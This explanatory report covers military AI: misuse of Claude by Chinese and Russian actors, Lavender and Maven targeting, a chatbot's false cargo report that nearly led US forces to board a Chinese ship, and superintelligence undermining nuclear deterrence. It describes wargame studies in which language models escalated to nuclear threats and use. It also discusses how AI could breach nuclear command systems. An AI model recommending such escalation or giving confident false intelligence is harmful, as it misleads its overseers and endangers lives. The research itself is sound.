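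Distillation, or training a model on the answers of a rival's model, gives a laboratory some of the rival's progress without the rival's computing costs. It copies less than stealing the weights would, because the new model learns only from those answers. Anthropic warns that the copy also lacks the original's safeguards against misuse.

Some Chinese users did not know they were using an American model. Anthropic found that Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, had secretly passed customers' requests to Claude and shown them Claude's replies. One customer, who Anthropic thought was probably connected with the PLA, uploaded surveillance footage of a man in Chengdu, including video from cameras outside PLA buildings. DeepSeek similarly passed on requests from a computer operator handling data from a Russian defence agency, exposing working passwords for a Russian government database.

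Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment (Internazionale, *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*, 2026). China's foreign ministry said it was unaware of the report and opposed smears against China, and the Russian embassy in Washington did not answer questions (The Straits Times, *How Anthropic says Claude was used for weapons, spying and cyber operations*). Outsiders can't check most of Anthropic's evidence. The company competes with Alibaba and has campaigned for limits on chip exports to China, so it benefits when people believe such accusations. Still, it distinguishes between what it knows and what it suspects, and its account agrees with other reports. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, July 2026) reported that Chinese researchers had used OpenAI and Anthropic models to train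 AI for defence.

It seems odd that Chinese weapons engineers would give their plans to an American company when Chinese models are available. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude* suggests that Claude was probably better at the work or more convenient. If so, these engineers risked exposure rather than use Chinese models. But they were only a few users, and other PLA programmes may do well with domestic models.

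### Putin's remark and Russia's shortage of chips

On 1 September 2017 Vladimir Putin told Russian schoolchildren that whoever became the leader in AI would rule the world. He added that nobody should have a monopoly, and that if Russia took the lead it would share its knowledge, as it did with nuclear technology. Russia was already behind, so his remarks sound at least as much like worry as ambition, though people often quote the first one as a declaration of intent.

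Russia adopted a national AI strategy in 2019, but its invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made the strategy much harder to carry out. The Taiwanese company TSMC stopped making Russian-designed processors, and Russian factories can produce only much older types of chip. By the Russian government's count, about 100,000 computer specialists left the country that year. Russia's most powerful listed supercomputer, which the internet company Yandex built in 2021, had about 1,600 Nvidia chips, while the data centre that Elon Musk's company xAI opened in 2024 had 100,000 newer ones.

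Russia therefore depends heavily on what it can import, copy or steal. At the end of 2024 Putin ordered his government and the state bank Sberbank to work with China on AI. The congressional commission estimates that China supplies 90% of Russia's imports of sanctioned technology, according to Gertz in *China speeding up U.S. subversion, global expansion, report warns*.

Anthropic reported that a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to find intermediaries in China and Hong Kong who could supply European goods. He told his director in writing that the purpose was to get round European controls. Anthropic also reported that a Russian espionage group stole the complete developer software for a drone's vision system from a foreign supplier and spent several days working out how it was built. Anthropic said its attribution of the group was consistent with public reporting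 on Midnight Blizzard, which Western governments link to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

### AI-guided drones in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has given both armies a practical reason to put AI on small drones. A pilot normally steers an attack drone by watching video from its camera. Close to the target, jamming or the curve of the ground often breaks the radio link, and the drone crashes or misses. With terminal guidance, the pilot selects a target while the link still works. Software then follows the target's image from frame to frame and steers the drone towards it, even if the link fails.

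Expert, a Russian business magazine, divides the task into detection (where something is), recognition (what it looks like) and tracking (where it has moved). Tracking a tank that a pilot has already chosen is much easier than recognising one under a camouflage net. It also leaves the choice of target to a person.

Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a London research institute, found in early 2025 that 60% to 80% of Ukraine's small attack drones failed to reach their targets. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), by Kateryna Bondar, estimates that autonomous guidance raises the success rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. If the rates are 15% and 75% and each attempt is independent, a unit needs 15 ordinary drones or two guided ones to have at least a 90% chance of one or more hits.

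These are field estimates, not results of a controlled trial. Units may save guided drones for clear weather and easy targets, which would make the software look better than it is, or for places with the worst jamming, which would make it look worse. Both armies can also avoid jamming more simply with drones that trail a long optical fibre and need no radio link.

Russia has comparable equipment. In November 2025 the state arms group Rostec announced series production of the GOEN-60, an observation system for attack drones that uses a neural network to detect targets. Expert's report on the announcement gives no figures for how often the system finds the right target. The announcement shows that Rostec considers the system finished, but not how many units have reached the front or how well they work in smoke and snow.

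Ukraine's military intelligence service has examined a Russian drone, the V2U, which it says can search for and select targets without a pilot. In June 2025 the service reported that the drone's AI ran on a small Chinese-made computer with an Nvidia module. This account comes from Russia's enemy, but the parts it describes are plausible because hobbyists can buy similar ones.

Other Russian work is less advanced than it sounds. Anthropic found a small group, probably freelancers, using Claude to write software for a swarm of attack drones that could choose targets, including people, and detonate without human approval. The group had trained the swarm's vision system on combat footage from Ukraine, but had tested the swarm only in simulation, with some of the code running on real circuit boards. The group claimed to have money from the defence ministry. Anthropic could not confirm this and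 did not consider the group part of the Russian state.

According to *Expert*, real swarms remain difficult because the drones overload their radio links, each can carry only a small computer, and one operator can't watch them all. As the number of drones grows, the operator has to leave more decisions to the machines. Vadim Kozyulin, an arms-control specialist at the PIR Center in Moscow, warns in the same article that people will eventually slow the process so much that armed forces will find it more effective to remove people from it.

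Russia has also changed how it organises its drone forces, which may matter as much as better software. Its navy began forming regiments of unmanned systems on 1 July 2026, and its Rubikon centre combines front-line operations with research, so engineers quickly learn what failed. ISW's *China-Taiwan Update, July 31, 2026* (2026) reports that the PLA is particularly interested in Rubikon, but that Russia's experience probably cannot teach the PLA everything it wants to know.

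### Doubts about both programmes

China has not fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979, so nobody knows how its software or its officers would perform under attack. The PLA calls the complacency that develops in an army without a war "peace disease". *Peace Disease* (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman, 2026) examines whether the PLA is ready for battle, drawing partly on interviews with American, Japanese, Indian and other officers who have met its forces at sea, in the air and on land. The last chapter covers ways to exploit the PLA's weaknesses.

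Chinese specialists have doubts too. Bresnick, one of the researchers who studied the tenders, had earlier reviewed dozens of Chinese journal articles on AI and war. Many of the specialists who wrote them worried about poor military data, vulnerable networks and systems too unreliable for combat. Footage from exercises is a poor substitute for footage of an enemy trying to hide, and according to SANA, the congressional commission also reports that Chinese researchers see a shortage of varied, realistic data as an obstacle to better recognition by unmanned systems.

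Russia has plenty of combat data but a poor record with ambitious robot projects. It sent the Uran-9, a small unmanned tank, to Syria. Russian military researchers reported in 2018 that its operators had repeatedly lost contact with it and could control it only from a few hundred metres away, instead of the promised three kilometres. In early 2023 Dmitry Rogozin, a former head of the Russian space agency, promised that Marker combat robots would destroy Western tanks in Ukraine, but they had no visible effect on the war. Russia has done better with cheap additions to drones it already makes in large numbers.

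These failures are weak evidence about what either country could do with much better AI. If the PLA has already connected its sensors and weapons, it could add a more capable model to the same network fairly quickly. Russian engineers who can fit a small vision model to a drone could also fit a better one, if they could buy the hardware.

### How each country's weakness might shape its conduct

China's main technical weakness is its limited access to the best chips. According to SANA, the congressional commission found that China still cannot match its rivals in memory, chipmaking equipment, the most advanced processors, or the software that makes Nvidia chips useful. The PLA has asked for Nvidia and AMD chips in its tenders, and CSET's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (2026) uses those requests to argue for tighter restrictions. On 16 November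 2026 the US Commerce Department also announced rules on remote access, because Chinese companies could rent advanced chips in data centres abroad.

A country short of chips has good reason to concentrate on small models that run on drones and sensors, and to take what it can from foreign laboratories. If China heard that an American company was close to superintelligence, it would probably prefer copying or stealing the model to trying to match it from scratch. It would be more inclined to slow the American project if it thought it could not copy the model, or lacked the chips to run it.

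The untested command could make China more careful or more dangerous. Xi might hesitate to start a war with officers he doesn't trust and software that nobody has used in combat. But Gertz reports the commission's view that the purges have given Xi more personal power over war than any leader since Mao Zedong. The remaining generals may be reluctant to tell him that a favourable forecast is wrong. Probasco and colleagues warn that relying on AI to interpret world events could also complicate the signals governments send in a crisis. If Washington moved a carrier away from Taiwan to calm matters, a model trained on past crises might classify the move as preparation for an attack. The KGB's computer model could have misled Soviet leaders in a similar way.

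Russia has fewer ways to compete. It can't build a leading AI industry quickly without chips, and China decides how much help to give it. But it has more than 4,000 nuclear warheads in its military stockpile, while the Pentagon's latest report put China's total in the low 600s. An American breakthrough would therefore alarm Moscow most if it threatened those weapons or the means of ordering their use.

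Since 2020, Russia's published nuclear policy has included among its conditions for possible nuclear use an attack on critical state or military sites that would disrupt the response of its nuclear forces. A cyber attack could qualify, because the text does not limit this condition to attacks with bombs and missiles. Russia may answer American progress in AI mostly by making retaliation more certain, with new delivery systems, more dispersed forces, or greater reliance on arrangements like Perimeter. That would cost far less than catching up in AI, but would leave less time to correct a false alarm.

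## American and Israeli military AI in use, and how AI behaves in simulated crises

Outsiders know more about American and Israeli military AI than about Chinese or Russian systems, because officers have talked to journalists and one supplier quarrelled with the Pentagon in public. The United States and Israel have also used AI to find targets in large wars, which provides good evidence of how well people check the software's work. For crises between nuclear powers, researchers have mostly had to rely on simulations.

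### Project Maven and the Maven Smart System

Project Maven began because American drones recorded far more video than analysts could watch. Google supplied some of the early image-recognition software, but thousands of its employees objected and the company did not renew the contract. Palantir, an American data company, later built the Maven Smart System, which shows image-recognition results and other intelligence on a map. According to Defense One (2026), the system's main functions are generating targets, matching them with munitions, and assessing strike damage.

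Suppose a satellite photographs an area where an enemy is hiding missile launchers. A vision model marks a shape in the image as a possible launcher and gives it a confidence score. Maven places the mark on a map and compares it with other evidence, such as radar tracks, military databases and, once a war has begun, posts on social media. An analyst looks at the image and rejects the mark or nominates the launcher as a target. The software then suggests which aircraft or missiles could reach the launcher in time with a suitable warhead. The commander sees the target and the options on one screen, takes legal advice if necessary, and approves or refuses the strike. Afterwards, new images go through the same process to show whether the strike destroyed the launcher.

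Emelia Probasco, one of the researchers who studied the PLA's tenders, found in 2024 that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, could nearly match the targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war with about 20 people instead of about 2,000. Bloomberg reported the same year that the corps's soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, or less than 30% in snow. One officer said he could approve 80 targets an hour with Maven and 30 without it. That gave him 45 seconds per target instead of two minutes, so he had less time to notice the software's mistakes.

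### The Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

Israel had AI targeting systems before the war in Gaza began in October 2023. One of them, the Gospel, recommends buildings and other structures to attack. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli General Staff, said the army had once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza but produced 100 a day with AI during the fighting of May 2021.

Another system, Lavender, rates people as possible militants. The Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham described it in *+972 Magazine* in April 2024, using interviews with six intelligence officers. They said Lavender learned the habits of known militants, such as changing phones often or belonging to certain chat groups, and then scored nearly everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100. At one point it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The army approved the system for wide use after checking a sample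 of several hundred and finding that about 90% were correct.

One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that it was a man. Another program, called Where's Daddy?, alerted officers when a marked man entered his home. Two of the officers said that in the first weeks of the war the army allowed an attack on a junior militant to kill 15 or 20 civilians.

If the 90% figure held for the whole list of 37,000 people, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 of them. At 20 seconds each, one officer could have approved every name in about 206 hours. It is not publicly known how many people on the list the army attacked.

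The army denied using AI to identify militants or predict who was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts had to examine each target independently. The army's account is partly compatible with the officers', because busy officers could treat a database that ranks people as a list of recommendations. Six officers' accounts can't establish what happened across the whole army, and outsiders would need its records to learn how long the checks usually took. If the officers described the limit on civilian deaths correctly, commanders set it, and better software would not have changed it.

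### Language models and the Pentagon's 2026 strategy

Language models brought AI to the people who read and write reports. In May 2024 Microsoft announced that it was offering OpenAI's GPT-4 on top-secret networks, although the service still needed accreditation (Fortune, 2024). Around the same time, a Marine unit of about 2,500 people was sailing the Pacific, and its intelligence staff used generative AI for the first time to sort foreign intelligence and warn their superiors of local threats, according to OODA Loop's *Generative AI is learning to spy for the US military*.

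In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an AI Acceleration Strategy to make such use routine. He promised to "eliminate bureaucratic barriers", and his memo called for giving leading American models to all three million military and civilian staff at every level of classification (Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*). The department later said that more than 1.3 million people had used its chatbot site, GenAI.mil, and sent tens of millions of prompts within five months (TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials*).

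Hegseth also wanted contracts to allow "any lawful use" of a supplier's model, which led to a dispute with Anthropic, whose model Claude the armed forces already used on classified networks. Anthropic wanted to keep its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person's approval. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were too unreliable for such weapons. Pentagon officials replied that the law already restrained them and that a company should not decide which lawful operations they could carry out.

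Desmarais (2026) reported in *AI on the battlefield* that the Pentagon cancelled Anthropic's contract and turned to OpenAI when Anthropic refused to remove the limits. OpenAI said its agreement contained similar limits. According to Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China*, SpaceXAI reportedly agreed in February to let the armed forces use its Grok model, and Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon made agreements in May. The article describes the government's ban on Anthropic as brief.

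The Pentagon's complaint was reasonable because a supplier that can withdraw permission during a war is a military risk. But Anthropic probably knew better than the Pentagon how often Claude fails. Because several suppliers compete for the work, one company's limits can do little to restrain the armed forces. A government that wanted a firm rule against autonomous weapons would have to put it into law.

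### AI in the 2026 war with Iran

President Trump ordered the government to stop using Anthropic's tools hours before the United States attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces still used them in the attack, according to The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Strikes in Middle East Use Anthropic, Hours After Trump Ban* (2026). The forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Military Times cites a Washington Post report that software generated hundreds of strike coordinates in that time. Earlier press reports described the war as the first in which the United States used AI on a large scale to select targets.

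One of the strikes that February hit a school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed an estimated 120 children. Sources briefed on the preliminary findings told CNN that US Central Command had used outdated intelligence that did not show the school. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, an analyst had identified the building as a school in a note, but the people preparing the strike missed the note, and their computer systems did not exchange information properly.

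It is far from clear that AI contributed to this mistake. Sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people. The school was next to a Revolutionary Guard complex, a fixed site that planners would normally have selected in advance. Semafor reports that the AI is mostly for finding unknown or moving targets, such as Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan president whom American forces captured in January.

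The pace of the campaign, a thousand targets in a day or one every 86 seconds, could still have contributed. But if each target needed half an hour of checking, 63 people could have done the work in one eight-hour shift, so the number of targets alone did not make careful checks impossible. They would also have needed access to the analyst's note.

Chinese companies also used AI to combine satellite images with public data, then published details of American troop and equipment movements. The United States asked for distribution of such images to stop, according to the OECD's *Chinese AI Firms Expose U.S. Military Movements During Iran Conflict* (2026). In a war over Taiwan, a small country or a private company might reveal the position of either side's ships in the same way.

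### The Chinese ship

An AI error during the war could also have brought American and Chinese forces into conflict. CNN first reported it on 18 September 2026 in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026).

That spring, an analyst in an American special operations command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the cargo manifest of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The intelligence had come from US Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst used AI again to turn this conclusion into a standard intelligence report, then distributed it.

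The United States was at war partly to keep Iran from getting nuclear weapons, so the report caused immediate alarm, and the armed forces prepared to intercept the ship. Shortly before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report and discovered that an AI chatbot had produced it and misidentified the cargo. They called off the operation, and the ship continued its voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

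CNN relied on anonymous sources, and some details had more sources than others. Brittiney V (2026), in the blog post *“Entirely False” Cargo Identification*, gives the fullest count. Four people described the preparations to intercept the ship, and two said that armed personnel were getting ready to board it. One of those two and a fifth person said that military aircraft were already in the air. One source called the report "entirely false". The claim that the report "almost started a war" also came from one source. BOL News' *AI-generated false report puts Chinese ship in U.S. crosshairs* attributes both quotes to the same person, but The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* attributes them to different people.

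The ship's name and actual cargo remain secret. CNN could not find out whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. It is unclear whether the analyst knew that the chatbot had got the cargo wrong, and what checks the report passed before it reached the operation's planners. The Pentagon and the Pacific special operations command did not respond to CNN. Five sources are fairly good evidence for the main events, but the later articles mostly repeat CNN, so they don't corroborate it.

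How close this came to war is a matter of judgement. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese freighter, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. After weeks of argument, China accepted an inspection in Saudi Arabia, which found no such ingredients, and the dispute ended without violence. Analysts can make this kind of mistake without a chatbot. But China agreed to that inspection, while in 2026 armed Americans would have boarded the ship during a war, and a struggle with the crew could have killed people before either government understood what was happening.

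One of CNN's sources said AI tools had produced similar errors elsewhere in the intelligence services. According to Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*, several people thought young analysts were especially likely to trust the tools without enough questioning, and that AI had increased the pressure to produce reports quickly. The Maritime Executive reports that the armed forces also had no common rules for catching AI mistakes in identifying and selecting targets.

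### The first crisis simulations, 2024

The chatbot in the ship incident was wrong about a fact, but researchers have also studied what AI models do in a crisis when they have correct information. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) ran simulated games in which a single language model controlled all eight fictional countries. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama-2-Chat and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm.

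Each game lasted 14 turns, and each turn represented a day. The models chose from 27 actions, ranging from messages and trade talks to cyber attacks and nuclear strikes. Another model then described the consequences. Some games began peacefully, and others began after an invasion or a cyber attack. The researchers told the models that their actions would have real consequences and did not mention that the world was simulated.

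All five models escalated to some degree, most of them even after a peaceful start. The countries tended to enter arms races, and in rare cases one used nuclear weapons. Peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), but the violent actions were sometimes sudden and hard to predict. This would be a serious problem for an army, because it might test a model many times without seeing its worst behaviour.

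The experiment did not show whether people would have done better. Max Lamparth, one of the researchers, therefore worked with other colleagues on *Human vs. Machine* (2024), which compared people with models. Teams drawn from 214 national security experts played a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and GPT models simulated teams in the same crisis. Neither the experts nor the models had nuclear options. The models broadly agreed with the experts on many choices, but they were more aggressive on some and changed their answers when details of the scenario changed. Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made surprisingly little difference to the models' choices.

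### Payne's simulated nuclear crises, 2026

Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, had newer models play longer games against each other. In Payne (2026), *AI Arms and Influence*, each game was between two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960, each led by GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 or Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Twelve games had a deadline, and the other nine could last up to 40 turns.

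On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an intended action and privately chose its actual one. Both players' actions took effect at the same time. There were 30 options, from surrender to full nuclear war, and the player who chose the more aggressive one generally gained territory. A lead of five points won the game. Nuclear-level actions also had a 5% to 15% chance of going one to three steps further than the player intended, and the opponent saw only the result.

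The table gives each model's wins against the other two and the share of all its games in which it reached a given level.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Tactical nuclear use or higher | Strategic nuclear threat or higher | Full nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | 36% | 14% |
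| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | 29% | 7% |

In 95% of games, at least one player escalated to tactical nuclear use, meaning use against forces on the battlefield. Threats did little to restrain opponents, who de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear-level actions. The models sometimes reduced the violence, but none chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Gemini chose full nuclear war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident escalated an already extreme choice.

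GPT-5.2 changed most under time pressure. It was usually restrained when there was no deadline, and its opponents took advantage of this, but it reached the tactical level in every game with a deadline. Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadlines from the effect of the scenarios they appeared in. Still, a buyer who tested GPT-5.2 only in crises without a deadline might have concluded that it was safe.

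The 95% figure probably overstates how often the models used nuclear weapons. Payne's scale puts a strategic nuclear threat (850) and a final nuclear warning (950) above tactical use (450). A model that went straight to a threat would therefore count as having reached tactical use even if it had used no nuclear weapons. In one game Claude chose a strategic threat because it stayed "below actual nuclear use".

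The rules also rewarded escalation. A player gained ground by choosing a more aggressive action than its opponent, and the game ended in mutual destruction only if both chose full nuclear war on the same turn. A real leader could gain territory by escalating and still lose several cities. Some of the models' aggression may therefore simply have been good play in Payne's game. He also acknowledges that 21 games are too few to establish every pattern firmly.

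### Single questions instead of games

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues avoided this scoring problem in a larger study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (August 2026), by asking models for advice on one decision at a time. Of the 151 scenarios, 76 were crises or conflicts and the rest concerned arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers varied the country that the model was advising, asked every question five times, and collected about 380,000 answers from eight American and Chinese models.

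In the simulated crises, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model. They recommended using them in less than 2%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

Payne's results differ partly because he counted whole games instead of single decisions. His games lasted about 16 turns on average. A player with an independent 2% chance of using a nuclear weapon on each turn would use one in about 28% of games that long. Payne's players reached the tactical level in 64% to 86% of their games. His rules and his way of counting probably explain much of the remaining gap.

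The advice was also inconsistent. All five answers to the same crisis question agreed for only 43% of the questions, and for 24% a model recommended a nuclear option in some answers but not in others. An officer who asked only once would not see this inconsistency. The models chose nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. The difference could reflect bias or real differences in policy. In a small follow-up test, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

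Jensen and colleagues did not ask people the same questions, so nobody knows whether human experts would have been more cautious or more consistent. None of these experiments tested GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model.

### Players with nothing to lose

The main objection to all these experiments is that a model that orders a nuclear strike in a game suffers no consequences. Payne suggests that models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev during the Cuban missile crisis. He also suggests that human restraint may be weaker than it looks, because although no crisis between great powers has yet led to nuclear use, there have been few such crises.

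People in wargames are not in danger either. Rivera and colleagues cite earlier research finding that heavily computerised wargames were more likely to end in nuclear use, perhaps because the players felt the weight of their decisions less. Lamparth's comparison of people and models is therefore especially useful, even though the models are old, because both faced the same artificial situation.

This objection is a good reason not to treat the models as substitutes for presidents. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), which uses models to test theories of international relations, does not claim that they behave like leaders or states. The objection is weaker when deciding whether to use a model as an adviser, because a real AI adviser would also have nothing to lose. It might still behave differently from the models in the experiments, since an army would give it different instructions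 and data. The experiments are a reason to test such a system thoroughly, but they don't show how often it would recommend a nuclear threat.

### What a human in the loop can check

Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* welcomes this but warns that AI in sensors and intelligence work could give leaders false confidence in their information. A president might keep sole control of the decision and still rely on an assessment like the one about the Chinese ship.

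For other weapons, American policy does not always require a "human in the loop" to approve each target. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

People were involved at every stage of the ship incident. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, points out that the error happened under direct human supervision, while the public debate was mostly about AI escaping control. He is right about the supervision, but people also stopped the operation. The officials who stopped it examined how the report was produced, while those who began the preparations had apparently accepted its conclusion.

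That difference can matter more than whether a person is present. Suppose a chatbot makes a serious error in 50 of 1,000 reports, and people review every report. If they check the original evidence and catch 90% of the errors, five get through. If they see only a well-written summary and catch 10%, 45 get through.

In 1983 Petrov had the ground radars as an independent check. The report about the ship may have seemed to have several sources because the chatbot had combined intercepts with public data, but its conclusion came from that chatbot alone. The second use of AI then put the conclusion into a format that officers were used to trusting. Labeling the report as AI-written and attaching the manifest and intercepts would have made the problem easier to see.

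There is usually time for such checks before boarding a ship. A cargo ship travels at perhaps 15 knots, so commanders often have hours or days to ask for the original evidence. But leaders warned of incoming missiles have minutes, and may have to decide before anyone can examine the data behind an AI's assessment.

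## Whether superintelligence could defeat nuclear deterrence

A lead in AI would amount to a decisive strategic advantage over a nuclear power only if it could overcome the rival's second-strike capability.

To disarm a rival, an attacker can destroy its weapons before they launch, block the order to launch them, or shoot them down in flight. No single method has to work perfectly, but together they must reduce retaliation to a level the attacker's leaders would accept.

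### Lieber and Press before the AI race

The worry that technology might expose hidden weapons predates today's language models. In 2006 the American political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued that the United States might be able to destroy Russia's long-range nuclear forces in a surprise attack. Their model, as Pimpale summarises it in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, assigned 2,890 warheads to 799 targets. It assumed that Russian forces were on low alert and that Russia's leaders would need at least 15 minutes to respond. Pimpale calls several of the model's assumptions optimistic, and Russia's defences were then still recovering from the Soviet collapse.

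Lieber and Press argued more broadly in 2017 that the two ways states had protected their weapons, hardening and hiding them, were becoming less effective. Accurate missiles had already weakened hardening, and better sensors and computers were starting to make weapons easier to find. According to Pimpale, their discussion of submarines mentioned improved listening equipment, large-scale data analysis and underwater drones, but did not examine the effects in depth.

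The Cold War gives their argument some support. In the mid-1980s, American forces followed Soviet missile submarines so closely that the commander of the US Pacific Fleet later said "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were". This did not disarm the Soviet Union, which still had missiles in silos and on lorries, but it shows that submarines can be much easier to find than their owners believe. Pimpale thinks the United States has since lost this ability because Russian and Chinese submarines have become quieter.

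### What advanced AI might add

Hendrycks and colleagues list several breakthroughs that might end mutual deterrence. AI might locate every mobile launcher, or make the ocean "transparent" so that submarines could no longer hide. It might also design a missile defence good enough to stop retaliation, or produce deceptions elaborate enough to make the victim misread what was happening. They do not work out how any of these would be achieved.

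Pimpale tries to fill in the steps with a scenario set in the mid-2030s, when either the United States or China is well ahead in AI. The leading country's AI does most of the programming and much of the engineering for its defence industry, though it isn't necessarily superintelligent. He argues that the main technologies already exist in some form but are too expensive, or too slow to build, in the numbers a first strike would need. An attacker would have to delay a launch from the other side's silos, find most of its submarines and dispersed launchers, and intercept whatever was left.

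Submarines are the hardest part of a nuclear arsenal to find. No single sensor would find them all, and physics limits the range of some sensors. A submarine's magnetic field, for example, weakens with the cube of distance, so a detector twice as far away receives one-eighth of the signal. Chinese researchers developed a magnetic detector in 2017 that could reportedly work from six kilometres. A circle of that radius covers about 113 square kilometres, so watching the whole South China Sea at once would take some 31,000 such detectors. Satellites and underwater drones might narrow the search, and software could combine signals that are too faint to be useful separately.

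Pimpale thinks this could make enough submarines visible within two to four years, if AI greatly speeds up design and production. A new class of submarine would take at least five to seven years even with AI's help, so the defender could not replace its fleet in time. He acknowledges that a 2025 study by Stefanick found that new technology would help submarines more than their hunters over the next 20 years. He replies that a large lead in AI would give one side most of the new technology.

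Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrisons in peacetime, where they are easy to find. Once the launchers disperse, an attacker would have to use satellites and image-analysis software to follow them on roads and into shelters. Pimpale thinks this tracking could work against most launchers, but also thinks the defender could build tunnels and decoys fairly quickly.

Missile defence would need to improve the most. The United States has 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, and Pimpale estimates that each has a 55% chance of hitting its target. If misses are independent, firing four at one warhead would stop it about 96% of the time, but the 44 interceptors would then cover only 11 warheads. He imagines thousands of cheap interceptors on the ground and about 100,000 in orbit, which he thinks a country with a sufficient AI lead could build in three to five years. Even this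 system would probably fail against an intact arsenal, but its purpose would be to stop the few dozen missiles that a first strike had missed.

AI would help most directly with attacks on command and control, which are mostly software and intelligence work. An attacker that confused the warning sensors or cut communications might delay a launch order until its strike had destroyed the silos. But the attacker could not be sure in advance that this would work, and a target that noticed the intrusion might raise its alert level. Killing the target's leaders would also cause delay, but it would leave nobody with clear authority to surrender.

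### The estimate of two to five years

Pimpale estimates that the whole process would take two to five years after a country gains a sufficient lead in AI. This is a judgement, and he describes his analysis as qualitative because much of the necessary information is secret. He is particularly unsure about manufacturing. AI might design a cheap interceptor quickly, but building 100,000 of them depends on factory skills that nobody has written down.

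The United States would also have to keep its lead in AI until the build-up was finished. Pimpale estimates that it is now about seven months ahead of China, and the shortest build-up he describes takes 24 months. Unless the gap widened, China would have comparable AI well before the Americans finished. He thinks the gap might widen, because better AI speeds up AI research.

The attack works best as a complete surprise, when the mobile launchers are in their garages and most of the submarines are in port. But Pimpale also says that the scheme depends on missile defence to be viable, and a country can't hide 100,000 interceptors in orbit. A rival that watched them go up would have years to send its submarines to sea and spread out its launchers. He accepts that the shield suits an open build-up, meant to make the rival give in without a fight, better than a secret one.

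He answers that the leading country would defeat each countermeasure faster than the rival could invent new ones. That is plausible for software but less so for tunnels and dummy launchers, which the rival can probably build more cheaply and quickly than the leading country can build the satellites needed to see through them.

### Fearon's countermeasures

James Fearon makes the opposing case in his 2025 essay *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, part of the collection by Kreps and colleagues. He argues that a nuclear state could frustrate a superintelligent opponent even without advanced AI of its own.

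Before nuclear weapons, a country usually had to defeat an enemy's army before it could destroy the enemy's cities, so size and wealth mattered a great deal. Now a poor country with nuclear weapons can threaten a rich one directly. North Korea has a tiny economy and less than half of South Korea's population, yet the United States can't safely invade it. Fearon concludes that even explosive economic growth from AI would not let its owner conquer a nuclear state. The owner would also need AI to make possible either a disarming first strike or a nearly perfect defence, and he describes ways to prevent both.

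**Isolated networks.** Governments can separate nuclear command computers from outside networks (an air gap). They already do this to some extent and could do it more rigorously. Some links must remain, because submarines at sea receive their orders by radio, but officers could check encrypted messages against random codes printed on paper. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, add that the weapons themselves are not networked and can work with 1950s technology. They acknowledge that AI might still attack the systems that transmit launch orders. Air gaps also sometimes fail. Stuxnet, for example, reached isolated computers at Natanz, probably on a USB drive.

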